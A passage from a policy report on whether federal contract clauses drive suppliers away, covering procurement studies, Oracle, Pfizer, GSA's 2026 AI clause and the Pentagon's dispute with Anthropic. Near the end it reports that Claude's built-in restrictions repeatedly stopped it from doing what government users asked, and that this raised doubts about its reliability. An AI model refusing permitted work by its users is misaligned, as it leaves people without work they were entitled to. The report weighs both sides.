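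A court blocked the mandate nationwide in December 2021, and GSA announced that it would not enforce the clause (SAM Daily, 2021). Firms that had never accepted it could again receive new orders. GSA began removing the clause from its contracts after the president revoked the underlying order in May 2023, according to GSA's *COVID Safety Protocols for Federal Contractors* (2023). A firm that expected the courts to step in could refuse for a few weeks and lose little, so even an exact count of refusals would not separate the firms the clause deterred from those waiting for a ruling.

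All these firms had also already paid to get onto the schedule, so their acceptance is weak evidence that a newcomer would accept too.

### Counting bidders

Bidder counts reflect newcomers better, because any qualified firm can bid. Some of the research concerns prevailing-wage laws, which require construction firms to pay a set local wage on public projects. In a 2001 survey, public officials in Kentucky agreed that such rules reduce the number of bidders, and only six said the rules increase it. Jaewhan Kim and colleagues later studied contractors' actual bidding and found no evidence that the rules reduced the number of bidders or discouraged nonunion firms, according to a summary by LCPtracker, a compliance vendor.

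The officials' opinion was reasonable but seems to have been wrong. One likely explanation is that every bidder has to pay the same wage, so each can include the cost in its price. Many of the defense surveys also asked people what they thought kept other firms away, so their answers could be wrong in the same way.

The evidence on environmental terms in European tenders is more divided. The main studies, all using French data, are *The Green Transition and Competition in Public Procurement* (Arve and Desrieux, 2024), *Is Green Public Procurement a deterrent for SMEs* (Deschamps, 2025), and *Environmental Criteria and Clauses in Public Procurement* (Deschamps, Maréchal and Morand, 2026). Environmental terms can be award criteria, which earn bidders points, or clauses, which bind the winner.

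| Study | Sample | Environmental term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arve and Desrieux | 6,133 large contracts from 115 cities and metropolitan authorities, 2017–2019 | Award criterion | About 0.54 fewer bidders (−13.6%) |
| Deschamps | About 10,000 procedures, 2022–2023 | Clauses and award criteria | More participation by small and medium-sized firms |
| Deschamps and colleagues | 50,000 procedures, 2022–2023 | Clauses and award criteria | More participation overall |

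Arve and Desrieux compared contracts with and without an environmental criterion, controlling for the type of contract, the selection procedure and the city. The drop came entirely from services and construction. They found no drop for goods, perhaps because environmental standards already regulate how firms make them. If that is right, a term that repeats what the law already requires adds no cost for bidders.

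The environmental criterion may not have caused the 13.6 percent gap in bidders that Arve and Desrieux found. In most versions of their analysis, contracts that scored price also drew about 20 percent fewer bidders. They suggest that firms take a price criterion as a sign of fierce competition. It seems at least as likely that cities use different criteria for different kinds of purchase, and that those purchases would attract different numbers of firms anyway.

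Deschamps and colleagues explain how a clause could raise the number of bidders. It excludes some firms and adds to everyone's costs, but the remaining firms can expect a better margin. Suppose a quotation costs $10,000 to prepare and cut-price rivals hold the winner's profit down to $40,000. Four bidders with equal chances can each expect to recover the cost of quoting, but five cannot, so Larkfield, as the fifth, stays out. If a clause excludes the cut-price firms and the winner's profit rises to $60,000 after compliance costs, six bidders can expect to recover that cost. The agency then has more bidders and probably pays a higher price.

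The French studies also cover different years. Environmental criteria were new to French procurement in 2017, and firms may have got used to them by 2022. Arve and Desrieux cite Swedish research on cleaning contracts that found little effect on bidder numbers, but also a study of electricity projects in which quality criteria deterred entry. These findings do not show that extra conditions generally drive bidders away. They are consistent with a modest loss of bidders in some markets, and none of the French or Swedish studies found a collapse.

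### A threshold for simplified buying

A change in US purchasing rules provides stronger evidence that regulation can prevent contracts. Below a certain dollar value, contracting officers may use simplified procedures and work from informal quotations. Above it, more procurement statutes apply, and officers usually have to write an evaluation plan, score formal proposals and risk protests from losing bidders.

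In fiscal 2011, the government raised this threshold from $100,000 to $150,000. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril 2019) estimates what would have happened if the threshold had not changed, using records of one-off federal contracts from 2006 to 2016, excluding research and development. It uses contracts far from either threshold, which the change should not have affected, to project the later distribution of contract sizes.

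Contracts had bunched just below $100,000, and after the threshold rose they bunched just below $150,000. This was partly because officers and firms shrank purchases to fit under the threshold. But about two-thirds of the extra contracts above the old threshold were purchases that would not otherwise have happened. Carril put these at 4,095 a year, about 7.5 percent of all contracts between $50,000 and $300,000. He found almost no effect when he applied the same method to years in which the threshold didn't move, which supports his estimate. His model implies that the heavier procedures cost the two sides an average of $12,800 per contract.

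This is a large response to a modest cost, but it doesn't necessarily show that suppliers were deterred, because Carril counted contracts, not bidders. An officer facing months of paperwork may drop a purchase before any supplier hears about it. But the median contract near the threshold attracted a single offer, so losing one firm could also have ended a purchase.

The result applies poorly to commercial software. Simplified procedures were available for commercial products up to a much higher limit, $7 million according to Carril, so Larkfield's $100,000 order would not have gone through the heavier process. Food, which agencies mostly buy as a commercial product, showed almost no bunching. The rules studied were also mainly about how officers choose a supplier, so the study supports the complaints companies made to RAND and NDIA about complicated buying procedures but provides little evidence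 about contract clauses.

Fewer bidders may not always leave the government worse off. In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) studied a rule that requires agencies to advertise certain contracts. Advertising attracted more bidders and lowered prices, but it also led to more cost overruns and delays.

### Oracle and the schedule's pricing clauses

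Oracle, which sells database and business software, left GSA's schedule in October 2016. The schedule then had two pricing clauses with no close equivalent in an ordinary software sale. One made suppliers report their commercial prices and discounts. The other tied the government's price to what a chosen group of commercial customers paid, so a deeper discount for those customers could require a price cut for the government. GSA acknowledged to Federal News Network that suppliers had to "monitor and control all of their commercial sale transactions", so the burden extended to their business outside government.

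Oracle's first departure from the GSA schedule was GSA's decision, so it can't count as deterrence. In 2011 Oracle paid just under $200 million to settle False Claims Act allegations that it had overcharged customers on the schedule. The next spring GSA canceled Oracle's schedule contract for professional services because the company had not met its terms, according to Washington Technology's *GSA kills Oracle's IT services contract* (2012). Washington Technology's *Oracle contract 'not in best interest' of gov't, official says* (2012) reported that agencies could still buy Oracle's software from resellers on the schedule.

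Oracle chose to leave the schedule in 2016, and this time it reportedly pulled its resellers off as well. Oracle declined to comment, but unnamed sources told Federal News Network that the reasons were compliance work, the threat of False Claims Act suits and a new rule requiring monthly sales reports. Procurement lawyers gave similar reasons to Wilson (2016) in *Oracle FSS Withdrawal Highlights Increasing Contractor Woes*.

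Oracle had accepted the pricing clauses for years and left while GSA was phasing them out in favor of the new reports, so the clauses alone don't easily explain its exit. Lawyers told Wilson that the switch might ease the burden for some contractors in the long run but would be expensive at first. Oracle may have left because the new requirement added to a burden that had already built up.

Selling through resellers had also stopped being a safe way to avoid the problem. In 2015, the software company VMware and its reseller Carahsoft paid $75.5 million to settle claims that they had misrepresented VMware's commercial prices. A software maker could now face a claim over its resellers' sales, which probably explains why Oracle withdrew its resellers too.

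Leaving put only a small share of Oracle's revenue at risk. The company had $38.2 billion in revenue worldwide in 2015, and Federal News Network estimated that federal sales made up about 6 percent of it, even with a generous guess at reseller sales. Oracle could also keep selling through other federal contracts, including the Army's, so it was deterred from one sales channel but not from the federal market.

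Oracle returned to the schedule through resellers. In February 2020 a reseller put Oracle's cloud services and hardware on its own schedule contract, according to Mythics' *Oracle Cloud, Engineered Systems, Servers and Storage Now Available* (2020). In July 2025, GSA (2025) announced an agreement giving agencies 75 percent off Oracle's licensed software. Oracle lists four schedule resellers through which agencies can get the discount. Of the five possible responses, Oracle's was to sell through resellers, with some negotiation.

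Smaller withdrawals are much harder to detect. One industry source told Federal News Network that a former employer did "whatever we could to minimize revenue on GSA schedules" and favored other federal contracts. Lawyers told Wilson they knew of companies that had quietly left the schedule or never joined. Some of these companies sold only to private customers, which is the clearest example of deterrence in this episode, but nobody named or counted them.

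### Pfizer and march-in rights

Companies that develop a drug or vaccine with federal money normally accept "march-in" rights, which let the government intervene if the company can't or won't make the product available on reasonable terms. Some lawyers think this covers charging an unreasonable price. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses of its COVID-19 vaccine. KPBS (2020) reported that the contract states that the government has no march-in rights.

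Pfizer kept the sale without accepting the clause, so its case counts as negotiating the clause away. The type of contract made this easier. Documents from HHS, the federal health department, confirm that the deal was an other transaction agreement, so the usual patent terms did not apply automatically and may never have been in the draft.

Pfizer also had an unusually strong bargaining position because it had a leading vaccine candidate during a pandemic. According to Landenberger (2020), in *Pfizer and Biontech to receive $1.95B for first batch of COVID-19 vaccine*, the company had also agreed to be paid only after it had made the vaccine and regulators had cleared it. Those terms put much of the risk on Pfizer and made the deal look more like buying a finished product than funding research, which weakens the usual argument for march-in rights.

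Other vaccine makers won smaller concessions. KPBS reported that some had narrowed the circumstances in which the government could step in. KEI, the advocacy group that published Love's figures on the NIH pricing clause, obtained five pandemic-era "other transaction" agreements and found that the parties had generally renegotiated the standard patent terms. The case is evidence about bargaining, but it doesn't show whether Pfizer would have refused the contract, because the government didn't insist.

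### Why some firms signed and others did not

Bargaining power seems to affect how a firm resists more than whether it does. Oracle was a large company, but every holder of the GSA schedule gets the same text, and changing it for Oracle would have encouraged the others to ask for the same. Oracle could therefore only accept the terms or leave. Pfizer, by contrast, was negotiating a single agreement and could get a sentence changed. When Oracle and GSA negotiated one to one in 2025, they reached a deal.

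Both companies avoided terms that affected their commercial prices or patents, which suggests that spillover was a cause. But many firms have accepted terms that reached beyond their government work. The Chinese equipment ban applied to a contractor's whole business, and companies kept signing agreements with NIH while its pricing clause was in force. The equipment ban may have been easier to accept because a firm only has to replace its cameras once, whereas a clause on commercial pricing applies to every discount its sales staff offer from then on.

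A reseller can take over the maker's paperwork, and that arrangement worked for Oracle's software until the VMware settlement. It works badly for a clause about the maker's own conduct, because the reseller has to rely on facts that only the maker knows, and the maker can still end up liable.

There is less evidence on how rivals affect a firm's decision to accept a clause. When all bidders must pay the same wage, accepting puts none of them at a disadvantage, and the number of bidders doesn't seem to fall. With vaccines, the government wanted several at once, so Pfizer faced little pressure to accept march-in rights just because a rival had accepted some.

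The business a firm gives up by refusing a clause may matter more than any of these factors. Oracle could leave the schedule and still sell to the Army. Federal News Network's industry source asked why anyone would use the schedule when they had "10 other choices" that did not lead to lawsuits. The equipment ban covered federal contracts generally, so a firm could avoid it only by giving up federal work.

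## The General Services Administration's AI clause of 2026

In 2026 GSA wrote a government-unique clause for AI, then revised it twice after companies warned that it would drive suppliers away. The clause, 552.239-7001, became mandatory on October 19 for new GSA contracts that buy large language models (LLMs). Two of its terms work as safety conditions: the government may run its own tests on a model, and the contractor must report changes that weaken the model's guardrails. GSA kept both terms but dropped or softened most of those that companies disliked.

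### Three versions in seven months

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6 as part of a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule. The draft followed a dispute in which the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA's draft would similarly have given agencies a license "for any lawful Government purpose", and it would have barred the AI system from refusing a request because of a company's discretionary policies.

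Companies at first had two weeks to comment. On March 19, a day before the deadline, GSA gave them until April 3 and removed the clause from the coming update, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA published a narrower draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and accepted comments until August 3.

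GSA issued the final text on September 28 as a class deviation, which departs from the agency's regulations and binds its contracting officers. The deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will bring another round of comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts of the clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) describes the last version.

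| Term | March 6 | June 17 | September 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "AI capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with two exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Conflict with commercial terms | The clause wins | The clause wins | The clause wins, including over click-through terms |
| Data and license | Government owns its data and custom work; license for any lawful purpose | Same ownership; license only for the contract's purposes | More protection for the contractor's own material |
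| Foreign components | Banned | Contractors "maximize" use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign parts allowed | Foreign-control rules need not flow down to fully open models or open-source components |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Contractor must "ensure" compliance | Mostly gone; "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate clauses for four types of provider | Only subcontractors that handle government data |
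| Liability for removing a failed system | Reasonable costs, no cap | Only after notice and a failure to fix; officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | Same, but must explain its findings if it penalizes bias | Right kept |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days, for material changes |

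The June draft was stricter than the March draft only on the "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order and require a model to be truthful and politically neutral. GSA removed the words "commercial efforts" from that requirement in June, then cut most of the section in September.

### The two safety conditions

The government may test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It can run automated tests at any time, and the first two drafts required the contractor to provide the tools for this.

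A contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that reduces a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, increases bias, or makes the model's answers worse or less truthful. The June draft required the notice to describe the change, its purpose, how the company evaluated it and any new limitations.

Both conditions are mild, since neither sets a standard that a model must meet, names a dangerous capability or requires a developer to test anything before release. The March draft could have made models less safe, because its ban on refusals might have stopped developers from enforcing their own limits on risky uses. TechNet, an association of technology companies, asked GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) to let providers keep "commercially necessary safeguards". GSA dropped the ban in June.

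Industry groups objected to the tests. TechNet complained that a company might have to fix a model without knowing what standard it had failed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) described audit rights based on undisclosed benchmarks as far outside commercial norms. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to drop its own benchmarks and automated tests and let contractors use widely accepted ones. If GSA kept its tests, the group wanted advance notice, limits on how often the government could test, and protection for trade secrets. It also said many AI software companies had no technical way to let the government run automated tests.

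These three groups objected mainly to secret criteria and to vague standards such as neutrality. None argued that safety testing was unreasonable in itself. The Business Software Alliance's list of what the government would assess included bias, truthfulness and ideological content, but not safety. The group's proposal would still have ended the government's own safety tests along with its other tests.

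GSA kept the right to test models and strengthened the government's power to suspend their use. The June draft allowed suspension until the contractor fixed a model's performance problems, while the final text allows it "at any time". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, supported testing for bias but worried about the reference to ideological content in the same sentence. Her concern is reasonable, since officials could use the same broad power to find a dangerous flaw or to punish a company whose model gave politically unwelcome answers.

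Companies also disliked having to report changes. At a public listening session in July, Menaka Kalaskar, a lawyer at the software company Palantir, objected to both the seven-day notice and a separate duty to announce planned material changes 30 days ahead. She called these notice periods "unworkable" for companies that sell software as an online service, according to FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA's proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026). TechNet said such rules imposed a "static operating model" on products that change continuously.

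That complaint applies much more strongly to the 30-day rule, which could delay an improvement by a month. The Business Software Alliance warned that the rule could also delay emergency security patches. However, the June draft applied it only to planned changes, so most emergency patches would probably have been exempt. The guardrail notice does not delay changes because it can be given afterward.

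The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked GSA to keep the guardrail notice but soften it. The coalition, which represents companies that sell commercial products to the government, wanted contractors to make only "reasonable efforts" to report changes, because a contractor using another company's model may never hear about them. But the seven days begin when the contractor identifies a change, so a contractor that never learned of one would arguably have broken no rule. The agency would be worse off, because it would not hear about the weaker guardrail either.

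### Why a reseller cannot bind the developer

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical software firm, adds a chat assistant to its scheduling software. The assistant uses a frontier developer's model, which Larkfield rents on the developer's standard terms. A federal hospital orders the software through a GSA contract. Larkfield has accepted the clause, but the developer has not.

The clause overrides any conflicting terms in Larkfield's license to the hospital, but not those in the developer's agreement with Larkfield. If the developer's terms allow its staff to review conversations for signs of abuse, and the clause restricts human access to government data, Larkfield has promised the government something it can't deliver. Larkfield would have to persuade the developer to change its terms, find another model or remove the assistant from the federal version.

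Under the March draft, Larkfield would have been responsible for the developer's compliance with the entire clause. Under the June draft, Larkfield could show due diligence either by including the relevant terms in its contract with the developer or by getting a written statement from the developer that it had met them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that neither would work, because the major providers do not negotiate their standard terms or write such statements for individual contracts.

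The Business Software Alliance called this a problem of requirements that have to "flow up". An ordinary subcontractor joins a particular federal project and expects federal terms, but a model developer usually has one general agreement with a software company, covering all of that company's customers. Larkfield might be asking the developer to change this agreement for a single $100,000 order.

Three Republican senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, raised a similar objection in a letter to GSA on June 11. They cited a new law that will stop the Pentagon from requiring contractors to pass a clause on to commercial subcontractors unless the clause is on a published list. The law does not bind GSA, but the Pentagon orders heavily through GSA contracts. The alliance warned that a company could face different terms for military and civilian orders of the same product. The senators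 wrote six days before GSA published its narrower draft, so they were responding to the March version.

GSA's final text partly addresses the problem. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause must flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate an LLM that processes government data for the product. Tying the requirement to government data helps publishers of open models, who may never see what an agency types into a copy that someone else runs. Nvidia, a chipmaker that supports open models, had argued that obligations should apply to whoever handles the data.

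It helps Larkfield less, because a frontier developer that runs the model on its own servers does handle the hospital's data, so Larkfield still needs the developer's cooperation. Larkfield must make "best efforts" to vet the developer, and it can cite flow-downs, written statements and a record of its own checks as evidence of compliance. That evidence may protect Larkfield from some claims, but it doesn't make the developer agree to anything.

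The coalition also suggested a simpler solution, in which GSA negotiates terms directly with frontier developers and publishes a list of those it has accepted. This seems clearly better for safety conditions, because the developer controls the guardrails and a reseller usually doesn't. A direct agreement would also show which terms a developer refuses, which is hard to tell from a reseller's complaint.

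### What companies predicted and what they asked for

GSA received 79 comments on the June draft. According to Washington Technology's *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule* (2026), most of the contractor groups in a sample of a dozen wanted GSA to revise it, not abandon it. The Professional Services Council (PSC) (2026), which represents federal contractors, welcomed several of the June changes before asking for more. The main positions on the two drafts were:

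| Commenter | Draft | Warning | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | March | Fewer providers, especially new ones | Revise |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | March | Discouraged providers and higher costs | Revise |
| Business Software Alliance | June | Less participation; agencies may go around GSA | Revise |
| Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | June | "Chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI | Revise |
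| Professional Services Council | June | Unworkable duties for developers of open models | Revise and phase in |
| Information Technology Industry Council | June | An "impossible performance standard" for bias | Drop the unbiased AI principles |
| Palantir | June | Sales will move to contracts outside GSA | Withdraw the clause |

Palantir went furthest in its objections, arguing that GSA had no independent authority to issue the clause and that the clause's terms broke the 1994 law protecting commercial purchases from government-unique requirements. In March, Venable had also asked, in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), what authority GSA had to depart from customary commercial practice. GSA did not grant Palantir's request and went ahead with a class deviation.

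But even Palantir did not threaten to leave the federal market. It said the clause would probably prevent it from selling AI products through GSA contracts, and that it expected its government customers to buy them through other contracts. Oracle made a similar shift when it left the GSA schedule in 2016. Palantir's prediction is believable because it has an agreement with the Army worth up to $10 billion. That agreement also means Palantir would lose much less by rejecting GSA's terms than by rejecting terms that applied across the government.

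Kalaskar also suggested that "the major LLM developers" might not accept GSA's terms. That would be much more serious, since agencies could become unable to get the best models through GSA, but Palantir doesn't speak for those developers.

The developers' own views are harder to establish. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Microsoft sent its own comment and was especially concerned about open and third-party models. OpenAI was represented through the Business Software Alliance. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft also joined more than 230 companies in signing a July letter that urged the protection of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The letter did not address the two safety conditions. Reporters described only some of the 79 comments, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta may have filed separately.

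Civil-society groups had different worries. The unbiased AI principles were a main concern in a joint letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology. After GSA issued the final text, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the pared-back version left less room for "political weaponization", but that an official could still try to coerce a company.

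### Were the warnings only bargaining?

The comment letters look more like negotiation than preparation to leave. The Business Software Alliance sent 18 pages of proposed edits, some of which only deleted single words. Companies that had decided to leave would be unlikely to seek such detailed changes. Industry groups also continued their warnings after GSA softened the clause. In April, when the draft would have banned foreign components, TechNet predicted that there would be fewer suppliers. After GSA issued the much softer final text, Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation praised "many improvements" but said parts of it "could hamper technology companies from participating".

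Negotiating also got GSA to revise the clause. In April, the law firm Bradley (2026) told contractors that the debate over whether the clause was good policy was largely over. It expected GSA to send the clause to schedule holders, who would have 60 days to accept it or risk losing their contracts. GSA instead published a substantially different draft two months later.

Even so, some companies might really have rejected the March version, which would have banned every component made or controlled by a non-US entity, including open-source code. The Business Software Alliance explained that even the softer June replacement was hard to meet because developers routinely adapt and combine open models, and records of where each part came from are often incomplete. A company that couldn't check its compliance would risk a claim under the False Claims Act by certifying it, so refusing might have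 been its only safe choice, whatever the contract was worth.

The "any lawful purpose" license could also have deterred developers that restrict how customers use their models. Since GSA removed both the license and the foreign ban before any supplier had to sign, nobody can know how many would have refused. The two explanations are compatible, because a warning that a company might leave is more useful in a negotiation if the company might really leave. The threat seems fairly credible for the March draft. It is much less convincing for the June draft, which contained neither term and on which most commenters asked for clearer definitions and narrower duties.

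GSA's concessions provide less evidence about the safety conditions, because the agency kept both with only small changes. If frontier developers and their resellers accept the final clause, that will be good evidence that mild duties of this kind do not deter them. It would not show that they would accept a stricter condition, such as a requirement to pass a safety test before release.

It is too early to compare these predictions fairly with what suppliers do. When FedScoop asked for reactions in early October, Palantir and Nvidia did not respond and Microsoft declined to comment, according to Will. GSA planned to add the clause to the schedule on November 6. If it gives existing holders the 60 days that Bradley described in the spring, they will have until January 5, 2027, to respond.

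Even then, the overall acceptance rate will be a poor measure of deterrence. The clause doesn't apply to contractors that aren't selling the government an LLM product, so a furniture company can sign it and change nothing. Some firms will be late accepting it for reasons unrelated to AI, as about 15 percent were with GSA's mostly administrative update in 2020. A more useful measure would be the number of companies selling LLM products through GSA that refuse the clause or take those products off their contracts.

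## What frontier AI developers stand to lose, and what terms they have taken

Frontier AI developers don't much resemble the firms in the older research. A single clause can wipe out the profit that Larkfield, the hypothetical software firm, makes on federal work. The largest AI developers earn so little of their revenue from agencies that they could afford to give it up, yet in 2025 they competed to supply agencies almost for free and accepted most of the contract terms. The clearest refusal came in February 2026, when Anthropic rejected a clause that would have removed its own limits on military use of its model.

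### How much of their revenue is federal

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) dates Anthropic's to July. Compared with a year's revenue, even the full amount is small:

| Company | Yearly revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent (2025) | About $400 billion | 0.05% |
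| OpenAI (2025) | About $13 billion | 1.5% |
| Anthropic (early 2026 rate) | $14–20 billion | 1–1.4% |
| Anthropic (third-quarter 2026 rate) | $67 billion | 0.3% |

The early figures for Anthropic come from Lightsource, which put the company's annual revenue rate near $20 billion in March 2026, up from about $14 billion a few weeks before. The last row is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

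The $200 million is a ceiling, and the work could take more than a year, so the table overstates what these agreements were worth, but it omits sales to civilian agencies and defense contractors. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told a court in March 2026 that the company had expected hundreds of millions of dollars that year from work tied to the Pentagon. Even $500 million would have been less than 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the lowest rate in the table.

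xAI is harder to place. SpaceX, a major contractor to NASA and the Pentagon, bought it in February 2026, so a quarrel over xAI's terms could put much more than chatbot sales at risk. Meta had no $200 million agreement. It publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, and since late 2024 has allowed US defense agencies to use them.

A developer that gets only a small share of its revenue from the federal government loses little by walking away, especially from a clause that would also impose costs on its other business. A clause that cost Anthropic 1 percent of its revenue, at the latest rate, would cost about $670 million a year, more than three times the full value of its Pentagon agreement.

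### Selling to agencies for a dollar

GSA spent the summer of 2025 negotiating government-wide discounts, including the one on Oracle's licensed software. The AI developers went much further than Oracle:

- **OpenAI** offered a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency.
- **Anthropic** offered Claude for $1 and included Congress and the courts.
- **Google** charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini through 2026.
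- **xAI** charged 42 cents for 18 months of Grok.

At these prices, the companies lost money on the sales themselves. The participation condition implies that they expected enough strategic value to outweigh both that loss and the burdens of federal work.

Part of that value is probably future revenue. Software companies often give a product away and charge once people depend on it, and an agency whose staff have used one chatbot for a year may not want to retrain them. Some of the value may be defensive, since Google and xAI made their offers after OpenAI set the price. If most of it is future sales, the offers show that developers expected the federal market to become profitable, and a costly clause could still change their minds.

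Developers also benefit from government work in ways that don't appear as federal revenue. A bank or hospital may trust a model more if the government uses it for sensitive work. Regular contact with officials may give a company some influence over AI policy, and good relations with the government help because it can also restrict the company's products. No one has estimated what these benefits are worth, and the $1 offers don't show how much developers value them, because developers may also have hoped for later sales.

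The offers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a year of chatbot access for office staff costs companies this size relatively little. They show that developers wanted government business, but not how much they would give up to keep it.

### The terms they accepted

In August 2025, GSA made the products of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI available through its schedule, under the schedule's standard clauses. The developers, or resellers acting for them, therefore accepted many of the terms that the Section 809 Panel had criticized. None of the three developers publicly cited those terms as a reason not to sell to the government.

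Frontier AI developers also accepted federal security review, some of them indirectly. Google obtained FedRAMP approval for Gemini. Anthropic at first reached many government users through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which already had approval, so the cloud companies paid much of the cost. Most small software firms would find it harder to get such help.

The closest precedent for a condition on how a model behaves is the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. He told agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles:

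- **Truth-seeking.** The model gives accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledges uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The developer doesn't deliberately build partisan judgments into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

Contracts must include these principles, and a vendor that loses a contract for breaking them may have to pay the cost of removing its model. Reasonable people disagree about what is neutral, but the order makes these terms less severe than they sound by letting developers meet the second principle largely through disclosure, such as sharing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) or test results. It also directs agencies to avoid requiring the model's trained weights where practicable.

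The White House budget office issued its guidance that December. At a minimum, agencies must ask for a few documents, such as the developer's acceptable use policy and a model card describing how the company trained and tested the model. They must also get a way for users to report bad answers. Large developers already publish most of this for other customers, so the added cost is small.

No leading developer publicly left the federal market over the order, and the companies made their cheap offers within weeks of it. But agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures, so the companies made those offers before they knew the contract wording. Their response shows that a vague political condition did not deter them in advance, but it is weaker evidence of how they would react if an official used the condition to penalize one of them.

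The Pentagon deals were other transaction agreements, and Anthropic used the freedom to negotiate to attach limits of its own.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. According to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the department insisted in September 2025 on being free to make "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

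In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that Amodei refused on February 26, saying the company could not "in good conscience accede". The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

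#### What each side argued

Anthropic argued that Claude isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law has not kept up with what AI can do with data. Much of what an agency could learn about a person by combining commercially available records may be lawful, so a promise to obey the law would not remove the concern. Anthropic also argued that it had no way to change the model or switch it off inside a classified system.

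The Pentagon argued that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide which lawful missions to carry out. It also doubted whether Claude would work when needed. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of the model in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the January 3 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the exchange.

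The military's worry had a basis in fact. According to the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Even if Anthropic couldn't alter a copy already in use, it could train the next version to behave differently. A commander could reasonably want to know about that before relying on the model.

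But this is an argument for choosing another supplier. It is not by itself a reason for civilian agencies to stop using Claude for paperwork, or for an arms manufacturer to stop using it in an office that does no Pentagon work.

#### Two courts, two designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The courts reached opposite results, but both decisions can stand.

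| Government action | What it did | Court decision |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | Told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Blocked, August 27 |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Barred them from any business with Anthropic | Blocked, August 27 |
| Designation under section 3252 of Title 10 | Labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a defense procurement law | Set aside, August 27 |
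| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law | Kept Claude out of Pentagon systems, including contractors' work on them | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she objected to the government using powers outside the contract to punish a company for refusing the contract's terms.

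In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the department's blacklist of Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Curi (2026), *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Curi describes the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

The September case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law lets an agency exclude a product if there is a risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. The agency must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that training a model to refuse some tasks was enough to meet it. He also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude entirely instead of examining each contractor's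 use of it.

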